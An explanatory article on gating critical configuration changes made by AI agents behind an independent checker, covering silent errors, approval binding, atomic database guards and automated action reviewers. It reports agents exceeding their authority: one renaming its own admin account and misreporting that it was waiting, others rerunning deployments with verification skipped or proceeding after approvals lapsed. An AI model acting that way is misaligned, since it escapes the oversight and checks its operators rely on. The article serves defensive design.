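# Cross-checking of critical configuration values by independent AI agents

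## Critical values and how a wrong one goes unnoticed

Cross-checking of configuration values is a safeguard for computer systems that AI agents operate. One agent chooses a setting, and a second agent must verify it before it takes effect. The safeguard is meant to catch honest mistakes, especially those that produce no error message. It resembles the two-person rule that organisations apply to some dangerous human actions.

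An AI agent is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, connected to software that lets it act. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "harness" for this software, which assembles the text the model reads, calls tools, keeps track of what has happened so far and schedules checks. It lets the model run commands on a server, edit files or change a customer's record, and look at the result of each action before choosing the next. In a multi-agent system, several agents divide one job and pass messages to one another. Often one agent plans and assigns the work, while others browse the web or write code.

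A configuration value is a setting that controls how a system behaves, such as a spending limit, a network address, a unit of measurement, a permission, or the number of days before old records are deleted. People have entered these values by hand for decades, sometimes incorrectly, and AI agents now write them too.

### What makes a value critical

A configuration value is critical when an error in it would cause serious or hard-to-reverse harm. That depends on how much the value affects, whether anyone can undo its effects, and how long the harm takes to show. Most values aren't critical and don't need a second check. If a dashboard is the wrong colour, for example, someone notices and changes it back.

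It can be hard to tell from a setting how much it affects. Cloudflare runs 1.1.1.1, a public service that translates website names into network addresses. According to Cloudflare (2025), a release on 6 June 2025 accidentally attached that service's address ranges to a different, unfinished service. Multiple engineers had reviewed the change without catching the mistake, and no alert fired because nothing changed for users. On 14 July, someone added an offline test location to the unfinished service. This triggered a worldwide refresh of the network configuration, and 1.1.1.1 went down for 62 minutes for most of its users.

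A case from May 2024 combined a long delay with a difficult recovery. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) describes how the company's operators set up a private cloud, a dedicated block of computing, for the Australian pension fund UniSuper. They followed the internal control protocols but left one parameter blank in an internal tool. The tool filled in a default that nobody knew about, which set a fixed term of one year with automatic deletion at the end. The private cloud worked for a year, and then the system deleted it without warning UniSuper, because warnings went out only for deletions that a customer had requested. Staff on both sides worked around the clock for several days to restore it, helped by backups that the deletion had not touched. An operator who sees a bad result a minute after a change knows what to undo, but few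 people would connect a failure to a change made a year earlier.

How critical a setting is also depends on where it is used. In *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild*, Ghorab, Abdel Latif and Saied (2026) examine Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. They criticise scanning tools that give each rule a fixed severity, because the damage from breaking a rule can vary greatly with the object affected and where it runs. For example, a wrong memory limit would probably do more damage on a payments database than on a throwaway test job, though the field is the same.

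These considerations should determine how much checking a change needs. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, sketch a scale. For a local change that is easy to reverse, they would require only a deterministic test and a record of the change's origin. For a data migration they would add a rehearsal of the rollback, and for payment or authorization logic they would require independent verification. The scale is illustrative and part of a theoretical framework that nobody has yet tested in the field. Still, it is hard to argue with the principle that a second agent, which takes time and money, should be used where a mistake would do serious harm.

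### Errors that raise no alarm

A silent error is a wrong value that a system accepts and applies without any failure message. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) likewise distinguishes silent failures from clean ones for agents' actions in general. In a clean failure, the system refuses the action, and the agent can read the refusal and try again. In a silent failure, the action takes effect incorrectly, without any signal to prompt a repair.

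In a hypothetical case, a company's policy requires it to keep backups of its customer database for 30 days. An agent assigned to apply the policy enters 30 in the retention period field, but the field is measured in hours, so the correct value is 30 × 24 = 720. The system accepts the number, backups keep running every four hours, and each one is logged as successful. After 30 hours, the system starts deleting copies that the policy says to keep, as configured. On a Thursday, someone discovers that a faulty script corrupted a table on Monday, and every remaining backup was made after the damage.

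The field is realistic. Microsoft's *Modify periodic backup interval and retention period in Azure Cosmos DB* documents a field named backupRetentionIntervalInHours in the configuration template for a cloud database. The service accepts any retention period from twice the backup interval up to 720 hours. The default backup interval is four hours, so the default minimum is 8, and both 30 and 720 are valid. The field's name includes the unit, which many setting names omit.

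A wrong unit is only one possible error. The table shows five kinds of error in the same field, assuming the field accepts whole numbers from 8 to 720.

| Kind of error | How it could happen in the retention field | Result of a type or range check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | The agent writes 30, meaning days | Accepted |
| Stale value | The policy used to demand 7 days; the agent works from an old copy and writes 168 | Accepted |
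| Wrong target | The agent writes 720, but on the test database | Accepted |
| Slipped digit | The agent writes 72 or 7,200 instead of 720 | 72 accepted, 7,200 refused |
| Valid but unintended | The agent leaves the field blank and a default of 8 hours applies | Accepted |

A type check tests the form of a value (a number, a date, a known identifier), and a range check compares it with a minimum and a maximum. Both take little effort and are worth having. The type check rejects the word "thirty" in a numeric field, and the range check rejects 7,200 if the maximum is lower. Neither can catch a wrong value that has the right form and falls within the range, and a wide range allows many such values.

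Wrong-target errors are hard to notice because the value itself may be valid. In April 2022, the software company Atlassian set out to remove an outdated app from its customers' sites, but the team requesting the deletion supplied identifiers for whole sites instead of for the app. Atlassian (2022) reports that the deletion interface accepted both kinds of identifier and treated the input as correct. Peer reviewers checked which interface the script called and how, but did not cross-check the identifiers. A rehearsal in the test environment could not have exposed the error, because those identifiers did not exist there. The first production run, on 30 sites, succeeded only because its list predated the mix-up. The next run deleted 883 sites in 23 minutes. Monitoring raised no alert because the deletions went through a standard workflow, and some customers waited up to 14 days for their sites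 to be restored. A stricter type check that accepted only app identifiers would have rejected the list.

Agents can similarly change the wrong part of a file. Althoubi applied 640 edits to Python files, using several edit formats. Edits that identified lines by number silently corrupted the file in 99.1% of trials when the file's contents had shifted by one line. Formats that quoted the code to be replaced and required an exact match failed cleanly instead.

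### What earlier research on configuration found

Engineers were studying this problem in systems configured by people before AI agents existed. In *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2016) gave the name "latent configuration errors" to wrong settings that a system neither checks nor uses when it starts. These errors surface only much later, often during another emergency. In one of their cases, the Squid web proxy had a setting that pointed to a program that did not exist. Squid needed the program only to rotate its logs, so it ran for days before it hung. The outage lasted more than seven hours, and the diagnosis took 48 hours.

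Xu and colleagues reported that latent errors made up just under half of customers' configuration issues at a large, unnamed US storage company, but 75% of the high-severity ones. They then examined 182 settings that govern functions such as backup, recovery and error handling in the source code of six mature systems. The software made no early check of 37 of these settings. The unchecked share ranged from 4.7% in the database MySQL to 38.6% in the file system HDFS. Systems rely on these settings when something else has already failed, so it is important to check them early.

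Xu and colleagues built a tool that runs, at startup and in a sandbox, the code that would later use each setting, and watches for anomalies. It caught 44 of 58 real latent errors. As they acknowledge, it cannot detect "legal misconfigurations", settings with valid values that fail to produce the behaviour someone intended. The 30 in the retention field is one of these. Squid's missing program eventually caused a visible fault, but the code that reads the retention period will run correctly with 30 for as long as the database exists, because nothing in the software records that the company wanted days. That information is in a policy document, and until recently only a person could read the document and compare it with the setting. A language model can now do this too, which is the main reason to consider using a second agent.

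### An agent that renamed its own account

Wang, Wen and colleagues trace one such mistake by an agent in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner, over the company chat, where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. It was logged into the chat as an administrator and could have searched the directory for Alex Turner. Instead, it opened the user administration page and renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied, and the agent never restored the account's name.

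A display name in a shared directory is a minor setting, but other people and programs rely on it to know whom they are talking to. The chat system accepted the new name because administrators may rename accounts. Two of the observations returned to the agent showed evidence of the error, but Wang and colleagues found no point in the run where it was detected or addressed. Rolling the agent back to an earlier state would not have helped, because the new name was stored in the company's system and not in the agent's memory. A check before the change took effect could have avoided that problem if someone had marked the directory as critical.

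This is a single simulated run, but the same study covers 95 other failed runs from six multi-agent systems, and neglect of evidence looks common in them. In 72% of them, something in the run contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reader of the unused evidence would have caught 74% of the failures. However, a language model annotated the runs without a human check of its reliability, and nobody reran the tasks with such a reader in place. The runs were question-answering and programming tasks in sandboxes, where no agent altered a shared system. The results support the claim that agents overlook evidence available to them, but they can't show how often a second agent would catch a wrong setting in a live system.

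### Proposer, checker and gate

The proposer is the agent that chooses a value, and the checker is the agent that verifies it before it takes effect. The gate is the point between proposal and effect where the system commits the change (makes it take effect), blocks it, or defers it to a person. The order of steps at the gate is important and complicated.

A checker can accept a wrong value, which is a false approval, or refuse a right one, which is a false rejection. The false-approval rate is the share of wrong values it accepts, and the false-rejection rate is the share of right values it refuses. Neither rate means much alone, since a checker that refuses everything never makes a false approval. Althoubi's work illustrates the trade-off, although the checker there is an ordinary program and the proposals are shell commands, the typed instructions that operate a computer. The full program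 accepted 4.2% of invalid commands and refused 10.0% of valid ones. Without its test of command options, it refused no valid commands but accepted half of the invalid ones. The program checked only the form of a command and, by design, did not judge whether the intended change was the right one. In the retention example, a false rejection of 720 delays a settings change for a while, which is much less serious than a false approval of 30, which can cause the company to lose its customer data.

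What a checker adds depends heavily on how independent it is of the proposer. Wang and Liu distinguish independence of model or method, of context, of criterion and of responsibility. They also name shared retrieval sources among the causes of common mistakes, which is reason enough to count the evidence source separately. In the retention example the five respects look like this:

- The model may differ or be the same. If one model plays both parts, whatever led it to read the field as days the first time may do so again.
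- Context is the text that each agent has in front of it. A checker that first reads the proposer's note, "retention set to 30 as per policy", starts from the mistake.
- The evidence source is the document, database or measurement that tells an agent what the value should be. If both agents rely on a summary that says only "retention: 30", neither of them ever sees a unit.
- The criterion is the test that the checker applies. Comparing the number in the field with the number in the policy yields a match, 30 and 30. Working out the age of the oldest backup that will survive does not.
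- Responsibility concerns who answers for accepting the change. Wang and Liu reserve that authority for people and institutions. An agent may supply evidence, but it cannot accept the remaining risk on anyone's behalf.

A checker can be independent of the first agent in only one respect, and running the two in separate processes may not make them independent in any. Wang, Wen and colleagues found incorrect verification in 44 of their 95 failed runs, and the verifiers failed in different ways. Some accepted a fact that another agent had made up. Others worked from the same inputs as the first agent and reached the same wrong decision. In a few runs, a garbled handoff had replaced the user's question, and the verifier confirmed a sound solution to the wrong task. A different model might have helped with some of these failures, but only checking the user's original request would have exposed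 the wrong task.

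## From proposal to effect: the steps of the gate

The gate is ordinary software, not a language model. It handles a proposal in the following order.

```
gate(proposal):
  if the setting is not on the critical list:
      write the value, log it, stop

  repeat at most 3 times:
      record   = fixed copy of the proposal, with a request identifier
      evidence = the gate's own copy of the sources that the record cites
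      verdict  = checker(record, evidence)

      if no verdict arrives in time:
          log it, defer to a person, stop

      if the verdict is "approve":
          in one transaction:
              test that target, evidence version and conditions still hold
              if they do, write the value and store the answer
          if the write succeeded: log it, stop

      log the block and the reasons for it
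      proposal = proposer's reply (a new value or new evidence)
      if the proposer withdraws: stop

  log it, defer to a person
```

Similar gates are already in wide use. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs an automated check before risky actions. This check became the default for new sessions on several plans on 14 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, offers a comparable reviewer. Both judge whether a command is dangerous and whether the user wanted it. They do not check whether a number is correct, but many of their design choices also apply to configuration values.

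### Which changes go to the checker

Since most values aren't critical, a gate should let most changes through unchecked. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where the agent can do little damage. A separate agent reviewed the other 720 and denied seven. The working agent then found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

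Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Claude Code sorts actions into three tiers. Read-only tools run without a check. So do edits to files inside the project folder, because people can review them later through version control. A checker reviews everything else. This is sensible for ordinary source code, but it can let critical values through unchecked. A retention period often sits in a template inside the project folder, and a deployment script may apply the template before anyone reviews it. A gate for configuration values should therefore select changes by setting and target, using a list that the system's operators maintain. The proposer shouldn't decide which changes to check, because an agent that mistakes hours for days has no reason to think its value is risky.

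The gate also has to check a change after any program that can alter it has run. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* describes this order for admission webhooks, outside programs that receive a requested change before the system accepts it. Kubernetes first runs the webhooks that can alter the request. If another program can fill in a blank field after the gate's check, a default like the one that deleted UniSuper's private cloud will get past any checker.

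### The proposal record

Before the checker starts, the gate makes a fixed copy of the proposal. UT Austin's *Models should verify each other*, a set of course slides on having one model review another's code, recommends such a copy for every round of review, even if the reviewer can read the live files. If those files change during the review, nobody can tell which version the reviewer approved. Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud infrastructure, can similarly save a plan to a file and later perform exactly the actions in it, according to the documentation from its maker, HashiCorp.

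For the retention setting, a correct record might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Value and unit | 720 hours | The gate can compare the unit with the one the field expects |
| Target | Retention period, production customer database | Exposes a right value on the wrong system |
| Current value | 168 hours | Shows the size and direction of the change |
| Source | Backup policy, section 3 | Tells the checker where to look |
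| Version and time of reading | Version 12, 2 March, 10:00 | Lets the gate notice a later edit |
| Request identifier | A unique code | Distinguishes a repeat from a new request |

The unit should have its own field in the record. An agent that assumes the value is in days would then write "30 days", and a simple program could reject it before any checker ran because the setting requires hours. This works only if the expected unit comes from the system's documentation and not from the proposer.

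The gate, rather than the agent, should also fill in the version number. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested both arrangements on the PostgreSQL database in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*. In 43.7% of its proposals, one small model, Phi-4-mini, wrote a different version number from the one it had seen. Sometimes that number happened to match the new version after a harmful change, so the database detected no conflict and accepted the write. Across three models, unsafe changes got through in 4.9% of decisions when the model wrote the number, and in none when the software recorded it.

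### Evidence and verdict

The checker needs the record, the sources it cites and a clear test to apply, but not the proposer's argument. UT Austin's slides advise against giving the reviewer the builder's diagnosis, because it anchors the reviewer. Anthropic goes further and removes all of the working agent's messages and tool outputs, so its checker sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions. When the engineers put the removed text back, the checker did worse on a test set of overeager actions. But without that text, the checker can't tell, for example, whether an agent that cancels a job looked up the job's identifier or made it up.

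For a configuration value, that drawback is too serious, because the main thing to check is where the number came from. It is better to drop the proposer's reasoning, keep its reference to the source, and have the gate fetch the source itself. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point about agents' actions that an agent is only vouching for itself when it supplies its own standard of correctness or its own evidence of the result.

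A verdict should come with reasons that someone can verify. In UT Austin's scheme, each of the reviewer's findings has a number, a location, a description of the failure, a severity and a required action. For the retention setting, a finding might read: "Blocker. The field is in hours. With 30, the oldest backup will be 30 hours old. Section 3 requires 30 days. Enter 720."

Giving reasons for a refusal also affects what the proposer does next. In the PostgreSQL study, Zheng and colleagues blocked changes that had become unsafe and varied what they told the agent. Agents that were told only that a version had changed, and saw a possibly outdated copy of the data, tried again 48.2% of the time. With current data, the retry rate fell to 26.6%. It fell to 5.2% when the message also explained that a precondition had failed, and to 1.6% when it named the precondition and its observed value. The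 models were small and the database would have stopped the retries anyway, but refusing without explanation clearly leads to many pointless retries.

### Disagreement and silence

The checker may be wrong, so a refusal can't always be final. UT Austin requires the builder to answer every finding once, by fixing the problem, citing evidence against the finding, investigating it or, if it is minor, acknowledging it. The reviewer checks the evidence in the next round and should give no weight to a claim that is only repeated more persuasively. If the proposer insists on 30 because the policy contains the number 30, the field's documentation can settle the dispute, as can a rehearsal that lists which backups would survive.

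Some disagreements have no such answer. The policy may require 30 days while a customer contract allows only 14, and two agents can't decide which one the company should break, so the number of rounds needs a limit. UT Austin's scheme sends any blocker left after the last round to a person, along with the exact point in dispute, and never treats reaching the limit as approval. Claude Code turns to a person after three denials in a row or 20 in total, or ends the process if nobody is there to ask. Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. The Claude Code and Codex limits cover a whole session or turn. For a single value, two or three rounds should be enough to read the relevant page and answer an objection.

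When a person overrules the checker, the override should be narrow. In Codex, an override covers one retry of the exact action that the reviewer denied. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which sees the override but can still refuse if the policy forbids it.

The checker may also fail to answer. A gate fails open if it then lets the change through, and fails closed if it holds the change back. Failing open is common in ordinary software because it keeps a broken checker from stopping all work. KEDA, a Kubernetes add-on that adjusts computing capacity to demand, fails open by default in version 2.13. Its *Admission Webhooks* guide states that Kubernetes accepts the change if the checking program is unavailable. Codex fails closed. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that an action does not run if its review breaks down or times out. After a timeout, Codex also sends the agent a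 message that the timeout does not prove the action is dangerous, so that the agent does not treat it as a verdict.

For critical values, the gate should fail closed and defer to a person. This usually leaves the old value in place, which is safe if the old value was safe. A new database has no old value, so blocking 720 might leave the default of 8 hours. The gate then has to hold back the database's launch as well as the setting.

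### What an approval covers

An approval should hold only for the value, target and version of the evidence that were checked. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends tying each decision to the exact proposal, resource, evidence version and policy version, and cancelling it when any of them changes. Terraform already does part of this. A saved plan contains the serial number of the system state it was based on, and Terraform compares that number with the latest one before it applies the plan, according to a reply in the forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*.

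Real products have got this wrong. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collected 17 security advisories for flaws, all since fixed, in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five, something changed after the approval. For example, OpenClaw still treated a user's approval to run a script as valid after someone had rewritten the script. In the other twelve, the approval had never covered what the product executed. In one of these, the screen showed a command without some of its arguments. An approval to "set retention as per policy" would have the same defect, because it fits a value of 30 as well as 720.

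Checkers also interpret approvals too broadly. Anthropic's checker let through 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but treated a vague instruction, such as "clean up the PR", as consent to a destructive step.

A subtler error arises when a gate tests each condition separately. Suppose one checker approved 720 under version 12 of the policy, and nobody cancelled that approval. The policy moves to version 13, and a second approval, given under version 13, is later withdrawn. If the gate checks for a live approval and then for any approval that cites the current policy, the first approval satisfies one check and the second satisfies the other, although no live approval covers 720 under the current policy. Santos-Grueiro calls this evidence pooling. The remedy is to require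 a single approval that meets every condition.

An approval should also work only once. Zhang and colleagues mark it as used before the change begins, so it cannot be reused after a crash or by a second worker.

### Who may write

None of these steps helps if the proposer can set the value directly. The proposer's account should be able to read the system and submit proposals, but only the gate's account should be able to write critical values. *L3M* (2026), which describes software for running agents, applies the same principle to programs. No agent both writes a program and runs it, and the gate's approval specifies the exact bytes that may run. Santos-Grueiro's computer-checked proofs guarantee that every change has a valid approval, but only if every write goes through the checked path.

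Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that the software around a model can enforce approval checkpoints. An instruction in the prompt isn't enough, since an agent can ignore it or lose track of it. The software also has to block indirect ways around the checkpoints. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost anything. Claude Code drops such blanket permissions when auto mode starts.

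An agent can bypass a check without bad intentions. In an example Anthropic adapted from its own incident log, a deployment failed a preliminary check and the agent reran the deployment with an option that skipped verification. Trębacz and colleagues attribute such behaviour to the agent's training, which rewards finishing the task and creates pressure to treat an approval step as an obstacle.

For the same reason, the proposer must not be able to edit the list of critical settings, the checker's instructions or the limits on rounds and time. Codex makes its own project configuration folder read-only to the agent. The policy document needs the same protection. An agent told to make the policy and the setting agree could change the policy to 30 hours, and the checker would then find that they match.

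The checker shouldn't have write access either. If it corrects a value itself, it becomes the proposer of a new value that nobody has checked.

### The gap between check and write

Suppose the checker reads the policy at 10:00 and approves 720 hours. At 10:02 the company shortens the period to 14 days because it has promised customers that it will erase their data sooner. At 10:03 the gate writes 720. The approval was correct when the checker gave it, but the right value is now 14 × 24 = 336 hours. Programmers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use race.

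A more careful checker can make the race more likely because it takes longer. On a laptop, Zheng and colleagues measured a median of about six seconds for a vote by two models, compared with milliseconds for a test inside the database. Much of the six seconds was spent loading the models. A proposal that waits from Friday evening to Monday morning for a person to review it leaves a gap of more than two days.

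Telling an agent to check again before it writes is not a dependable remedy, because not all models do so reliably. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks whose instructions allowed a change only while its approval and the underlying facts still held, then altered one of these partway through. Without a notice, GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead without authority in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. Some alterations were impossible to see, but of the 14 that the models' tools could have revealed, GPT-5.6 Sol missed eight and Sonnet missed nine. With a timely notice, GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead without authority in one run and Sonnet in none. When given a tool for looking up the current status, GPT-5.6 Sol used it in 34 runs and went ahead without authority in two. Sonnet used it in only 12 and still went ahead without authority in 22.

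The technical remedy is an atomic guard, a condition that the target system itself tests in the same transaction that writes the value. A transaction is a group of database operations that takes effect as a whole or not at all. If the setting and the policy's version number are in the same database, the guard can be part of the command:

```
UPDATE settings
SET    retention_hours = 720
WHERE  database_name = 'customers-production'
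  AND  retention_hours = 168
  AND  (SELECT version FROM policies WHERE name = 'backup') = 12;
```

If the policy has already moved to version 13, the command changes nothing, and the gate has to start again with fresh evidence.

The last line has a weakness, because it reads a different table from the one the command changes. In PostgreSQL, Zheng, Long and colleagues had one process delete an item while another was adding a reference to it. The deletion command included a check for references, but in all 100 trials with this timing the deletion went through anyway, because the check read the data as they stood before the other process had finished. These deletions stopped once both processes had to take the same lock before doing anything. For the retention setting, whoever updates the policy table must take the same lock as the gate.

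A guard can test the policy's version number or the specific fact that the write depends on. If someone corrects a spelling mistake in the policy, the version changes but the 30 days do not. A version test blocks the write, while a test that the required period is still 30 days lets it pass. The PostgreSQL study included 1,600 changes that left the pending action safe. The version test blocked the action in 80% of these cases, and a test of the relevant facts blocked it in none. Neither test let an unsafe action through under the conditions that the researchers had declared. For a value that an agent sets once a year, an unnecessary block hardly matters, so the simpler version test is usually good enough.

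### A live experiment

Besides running a larger simulated benchmark, Zheng, Li and colleagues tested a gate on working software. They built a small web service on SQLite, a database that fits in one file, and had agents propose three kinds of change: altering a table's structure, promoting a snapshot of the data and restarting a failed job. Twelve "contracts" specified when each change was safe. During some of the tests, a separate program, the writer, altered the database.

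There were 216 episodes, 36 for each of six conditions. In one condition nothing went wrong, and in another the writer made a harmless change. The other four were an outdated cache, a change after the last check, a lost response, and an outdated cache combined with a failed fresh read. Each of eight policies ran on every episode, starting from an identical copy of the database. A commit counted as unsafe if its contract's conditions were false at the moment of writing, or if it repeated a change that should happen only once.

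| Policy | Unsafe | Completed safely | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain commit, no check | 20.8% | 79.2% | 0% |
| Vote of two models, both using the cache | 9.3% | 48.6% | 0% |
| Vote of two models, one using a fresh read | 5.6% | 40.7% | 0% |
| Partial guard, tested before the write | 16.2% | 80.6% | 0% |
| Partial guard, tested inside the write | 13.0% | 81.0% | 0% |
| Vote with a fresh read, then partial guard inside the write | 2.8% | 41.2% | 0% |
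| Checks chosen by the age and health of the evidence, with partial guard | 4.2% | 68.5% | 16.7% |
| Full guard inside the write | 0% | 81.0% | 0% |

The votes reduced the number of unsafe changes but also prevented much of the work. One of the two models, Phi-4-mini, rejected almost every change to a table's structure regardless of the evidence, which makes the vote look better at catching unsafe changes than it is.

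In all 36 episodes with a late change, the writer acted after the last check and before the commit. Every policy that relied on model verdicts alone committed the same twelve unsafe changes. The models could not have caught them because all their evidence predated the late change. The full guard committed no unsafe change in any of the 216 episodes, including these 36, which puts its true rate of unsafe commits below about 1.4% for cases like these.

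The partial guard checked the state of the system and whether the change had already happened, but not whether an approval was still valid. It allowed 16 unsafe changes in the race when it ran as a separate step before the write, and nine when it ran inside the write. All nine involved a withdrawn approval or an extra condition that the guard didn't cover. The improvement was in the expected direction, but over the whole experiment it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

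The full guard's perfect score is less surprising given that the researchers scored safety by the same conditions the guard tested, and that the database held every fact those conditions needed. The experiment shows that an atomic guard works when someone can specify the whole condition, and that model checks before the write cannot replace it. It doesn't show how often real conditions can be fully specified. The experiment ran on one computer with one local service and one writer, and the models were small.

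The forced races also don't measure how common such races are. In a smaller test with random delays of up to 50 milliseconds, each policy had four races in 20 episodes and committed three unsafe changes, but the researchers chose those delays too. A race within six seconds is very unlikely for a retention policy, which may change once a year, but could happen many times a day for a stock level or an account balance.

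### Lost answers and the log

Sometimes the connection breaks after the gate sends a write but before an answer arrives, so the value may or may not have changed. Sending the write again can undo a later change. Suppose the first write set the value to 720, the policy then changed, and another agent correctly set 336. Repeating the first write would put 720 back.

The request identifier prevents this. The system stores its answer to each request, and if the same identifier arrives again, it returns the stored answer and writes nothing. In the live experiment, none of the 96 repeated requests had a duplicate effect. Without identifiers, repeated snapshot promotions produced duplicate entries, although SQLite itself refused duplicates of the other two kinds of change. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) sensibly adds that the system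 must refuse a request that reuses an old identifier with different content.

A write that reports success may still have done more than the checker approved. For example, it may have set off a database trigger, a small program that runs automatically when certain data change. On databases that allow it, Zhang and colleagues' EffectMatch system holds the transaction open, lists what has changed and compares the list with the approved result. In one example, an approved update to an invoice also triggered a notification that nobody had approved, and EffectMatch undid both. In comparative tests on 206 public business tasks, it stopped every incorrect commit the researchers tried and let every clean one through. The same comparison could reveal that a change to the retention period had also reset the backup interval.

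The gate then logs its decision, even when it blocks or defers the change. The entry should hold the frozen record, the evidence versions, the checker's model and instructions, the verdict with its reasons, the result of the guard and the value the system stored. Zheng, Li and colleagues kept similar records and used them to reconstruct the gate's decisions. If someone discovers a wrong retention period months later, the log will show whether the checker misread the policy, read an old version or never saw the change. Other agents also need the outcome so that they do not act as if a blocked change had gone through.

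### Conditions that a database cannot test

A guard protects only against hazards its author thought of. Zheng, Long and colleagues tested their guards against five hazards not listed in the guards' conditions, such as an expired approval and an exhausted quota. The guard that tested declared facts let all five through in every trial. A version test caught three, because those hazards had also changed the record's version.

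The information a write depends on is often in another system. For example, a cloud provider may hold the retention period while a company's own service holds the approval, and no single transaction covers both. In Santos-Grueiro's solution, the approval service issues a single-use, short-lived reservation for the exact change, and the target system uses it up in the same transaction as the write. If someone withdraws the approval after the reservation is issued, the change can still go through until the reservation expires, which limits the risk to a known period.

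Other conditions have no machine-readable form. A database can test whether the policy is still at version 12 and the field still contains 168, but not whether section 3 applies to this database, whether "30 days" means calendar days or working days, or whether a lawyer has asked the company to keep everything because of a dispute. Someone has to settle these questions from documents before the write, and a guard can then check only that those documents haven't changed since.

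## What the checker compares the value with

A checker can compare a proposed value with a fixed rule, with the documents that describe the setting, with a value it works out itself, or with what the system does when someone applies the value. These methods differ greatly in how much work they take and in which mistakes they catch. In the retention example, the policy requires 30 days, the field is in hours, and the proposer has entered 30 instead of 720.

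### Fixed rules

A fixed rule is a condition that an ordinary program can test. Some rules restrict a value's type or range, while consistency rules compare one field with another. For example, Azure Cosmos DB requires the retention period to be at least two backup intervals. The program rejects a value if it breaks any rule. It gives the same answer every time, usually within milliseconds.

In the retention example, 30 passes all three kinds. The company could write a stricter rule requiring the production customer database to keep its backups for at least 720 hours, which would reject 30, 72, 168 and the default of 8. But to write it, someone has to read the policy, notice that the field is in hours and multiply by 24, which is the second agent's job. And if the company later shortens the period to 14 days and nobody updates the rule, it will reject the correct value of 336. Such rules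 are worth writing for a few critical settings whose policies rarely change.

Some rules are exact and others only approximate, and Althoubi's study of shell commands used both kinds. The program passed each of 9,930 commands to the shell's own parser, looked up whether the named tool existed on the machine, and compared the command's options with a list extracted from the tool's help pages. The parser test and the lookup never rejected a valid command, because they tested exactly the property that makes a command valid. The option test caused all 198 false rejections because its list was incomplete. Each involved a real option that the program had failed to extract from the help text.

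For configuration values, this suggests testing a value against the service itself, if it offers such a test, instead of keeping a separate list of permitted values. It also suggests following Althoubi's recommendation that exact tests block an action and approximate ones only issue a warning. When the program gave no verdict on the most ambiguous kind of option, false rejections fell from 10.0% to 7.0% and it missed no additional errors, partly because none of the planted errors were of that kind. The invalid commands were artificial, and the only 42 commands written by a real model were all valid, so the study can't show how many of a model's own mistakes these tests would catch.

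An exact check also needs something in the proposal to match against the system. As the first section described, file edits that quote the text they replace are safer than edits that give a line number. Althoubi built an editing tool that refuses a quotation if it is too short or matches several places. The tool made one silent mistake in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51% of the single edits to files that had changed in the meantime, compared with 98% for a more permissive tool. Similarly, the gate has a name and an old value to match if the proposal is to "replace 168 with 720 on the production customer database", but not if it is to "set field 14 to 720".

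Collections of general-purpose rules are much less reliable than the shell's parser. *Configuration Defects in Kubernetes* (2025) examined eight rule-based tools and found that all of them missed 7 of the 15 categories of defect. Even the tool with the best average precision was right in only 28% of its warnings. *λ_A* (2026), a study of software for composing agents, applied rules to 835 configuration files for AI agents, and 46% of the warnings were false alarms. The study attributes this to settings whose meaning depends on the accompanying program code, which can't be taken into account by checking the file alone.

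### Changes that look right

A change can have the right form and seem sensible without fixing the original problem. *IaC-Guard-V* (Chauhan, 2026) had three language models repair 50 Terraform files and 20 Kubernetes files, each of which broke a rule in the security scanner Checkov. A repair passed if the file could still be parsed, the original warning was gone and no new warning had appeared.

Every repaired Terraform file could be parsed, but only 32% to 50% of first attempts passed all three tests, depending on the model and the prompt. In one case, the scanner had flagged an unencrypted disk, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned off the server's public network address and left the disk unencrypted. A hurried reviewer could easily accept this change, because turning off a public address looks like a security improvement. With the scanner's results and up to two more attempts, the models passed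 in 68% to 92% of cases. The Kubernetes files were easier, and both Claude models repaired all 20 with every prompt.

On Terraform, the models did worse with the prompt that named the broken rule and the affected lines than with the one that didn't name the rule, so leaving out the rule doesn't seem to explain the poor first attempts there. Chauhan suggests that the more detailed prompt made the models focus too narrowly on one part of a file in which several parts needed the same repair, and that the required output format introduced further errors.

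The higher pass rates after feedback need careful interpretation because the same scanner provided the feedback and checked the results. Ghorab and colleagues use a similar standard, counting a Kubernetes repair as correct when the file fits the official format and the rule-based tools no longer flag any problems. This is a reasonable way to measure whether a warning has gone away, but it can't distinguish the intended value from any other value that satisfies the rule. For example, if a scanner requires at least seven days of backups, 168 hours and 720 hours both pass.

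### A model reading the documents

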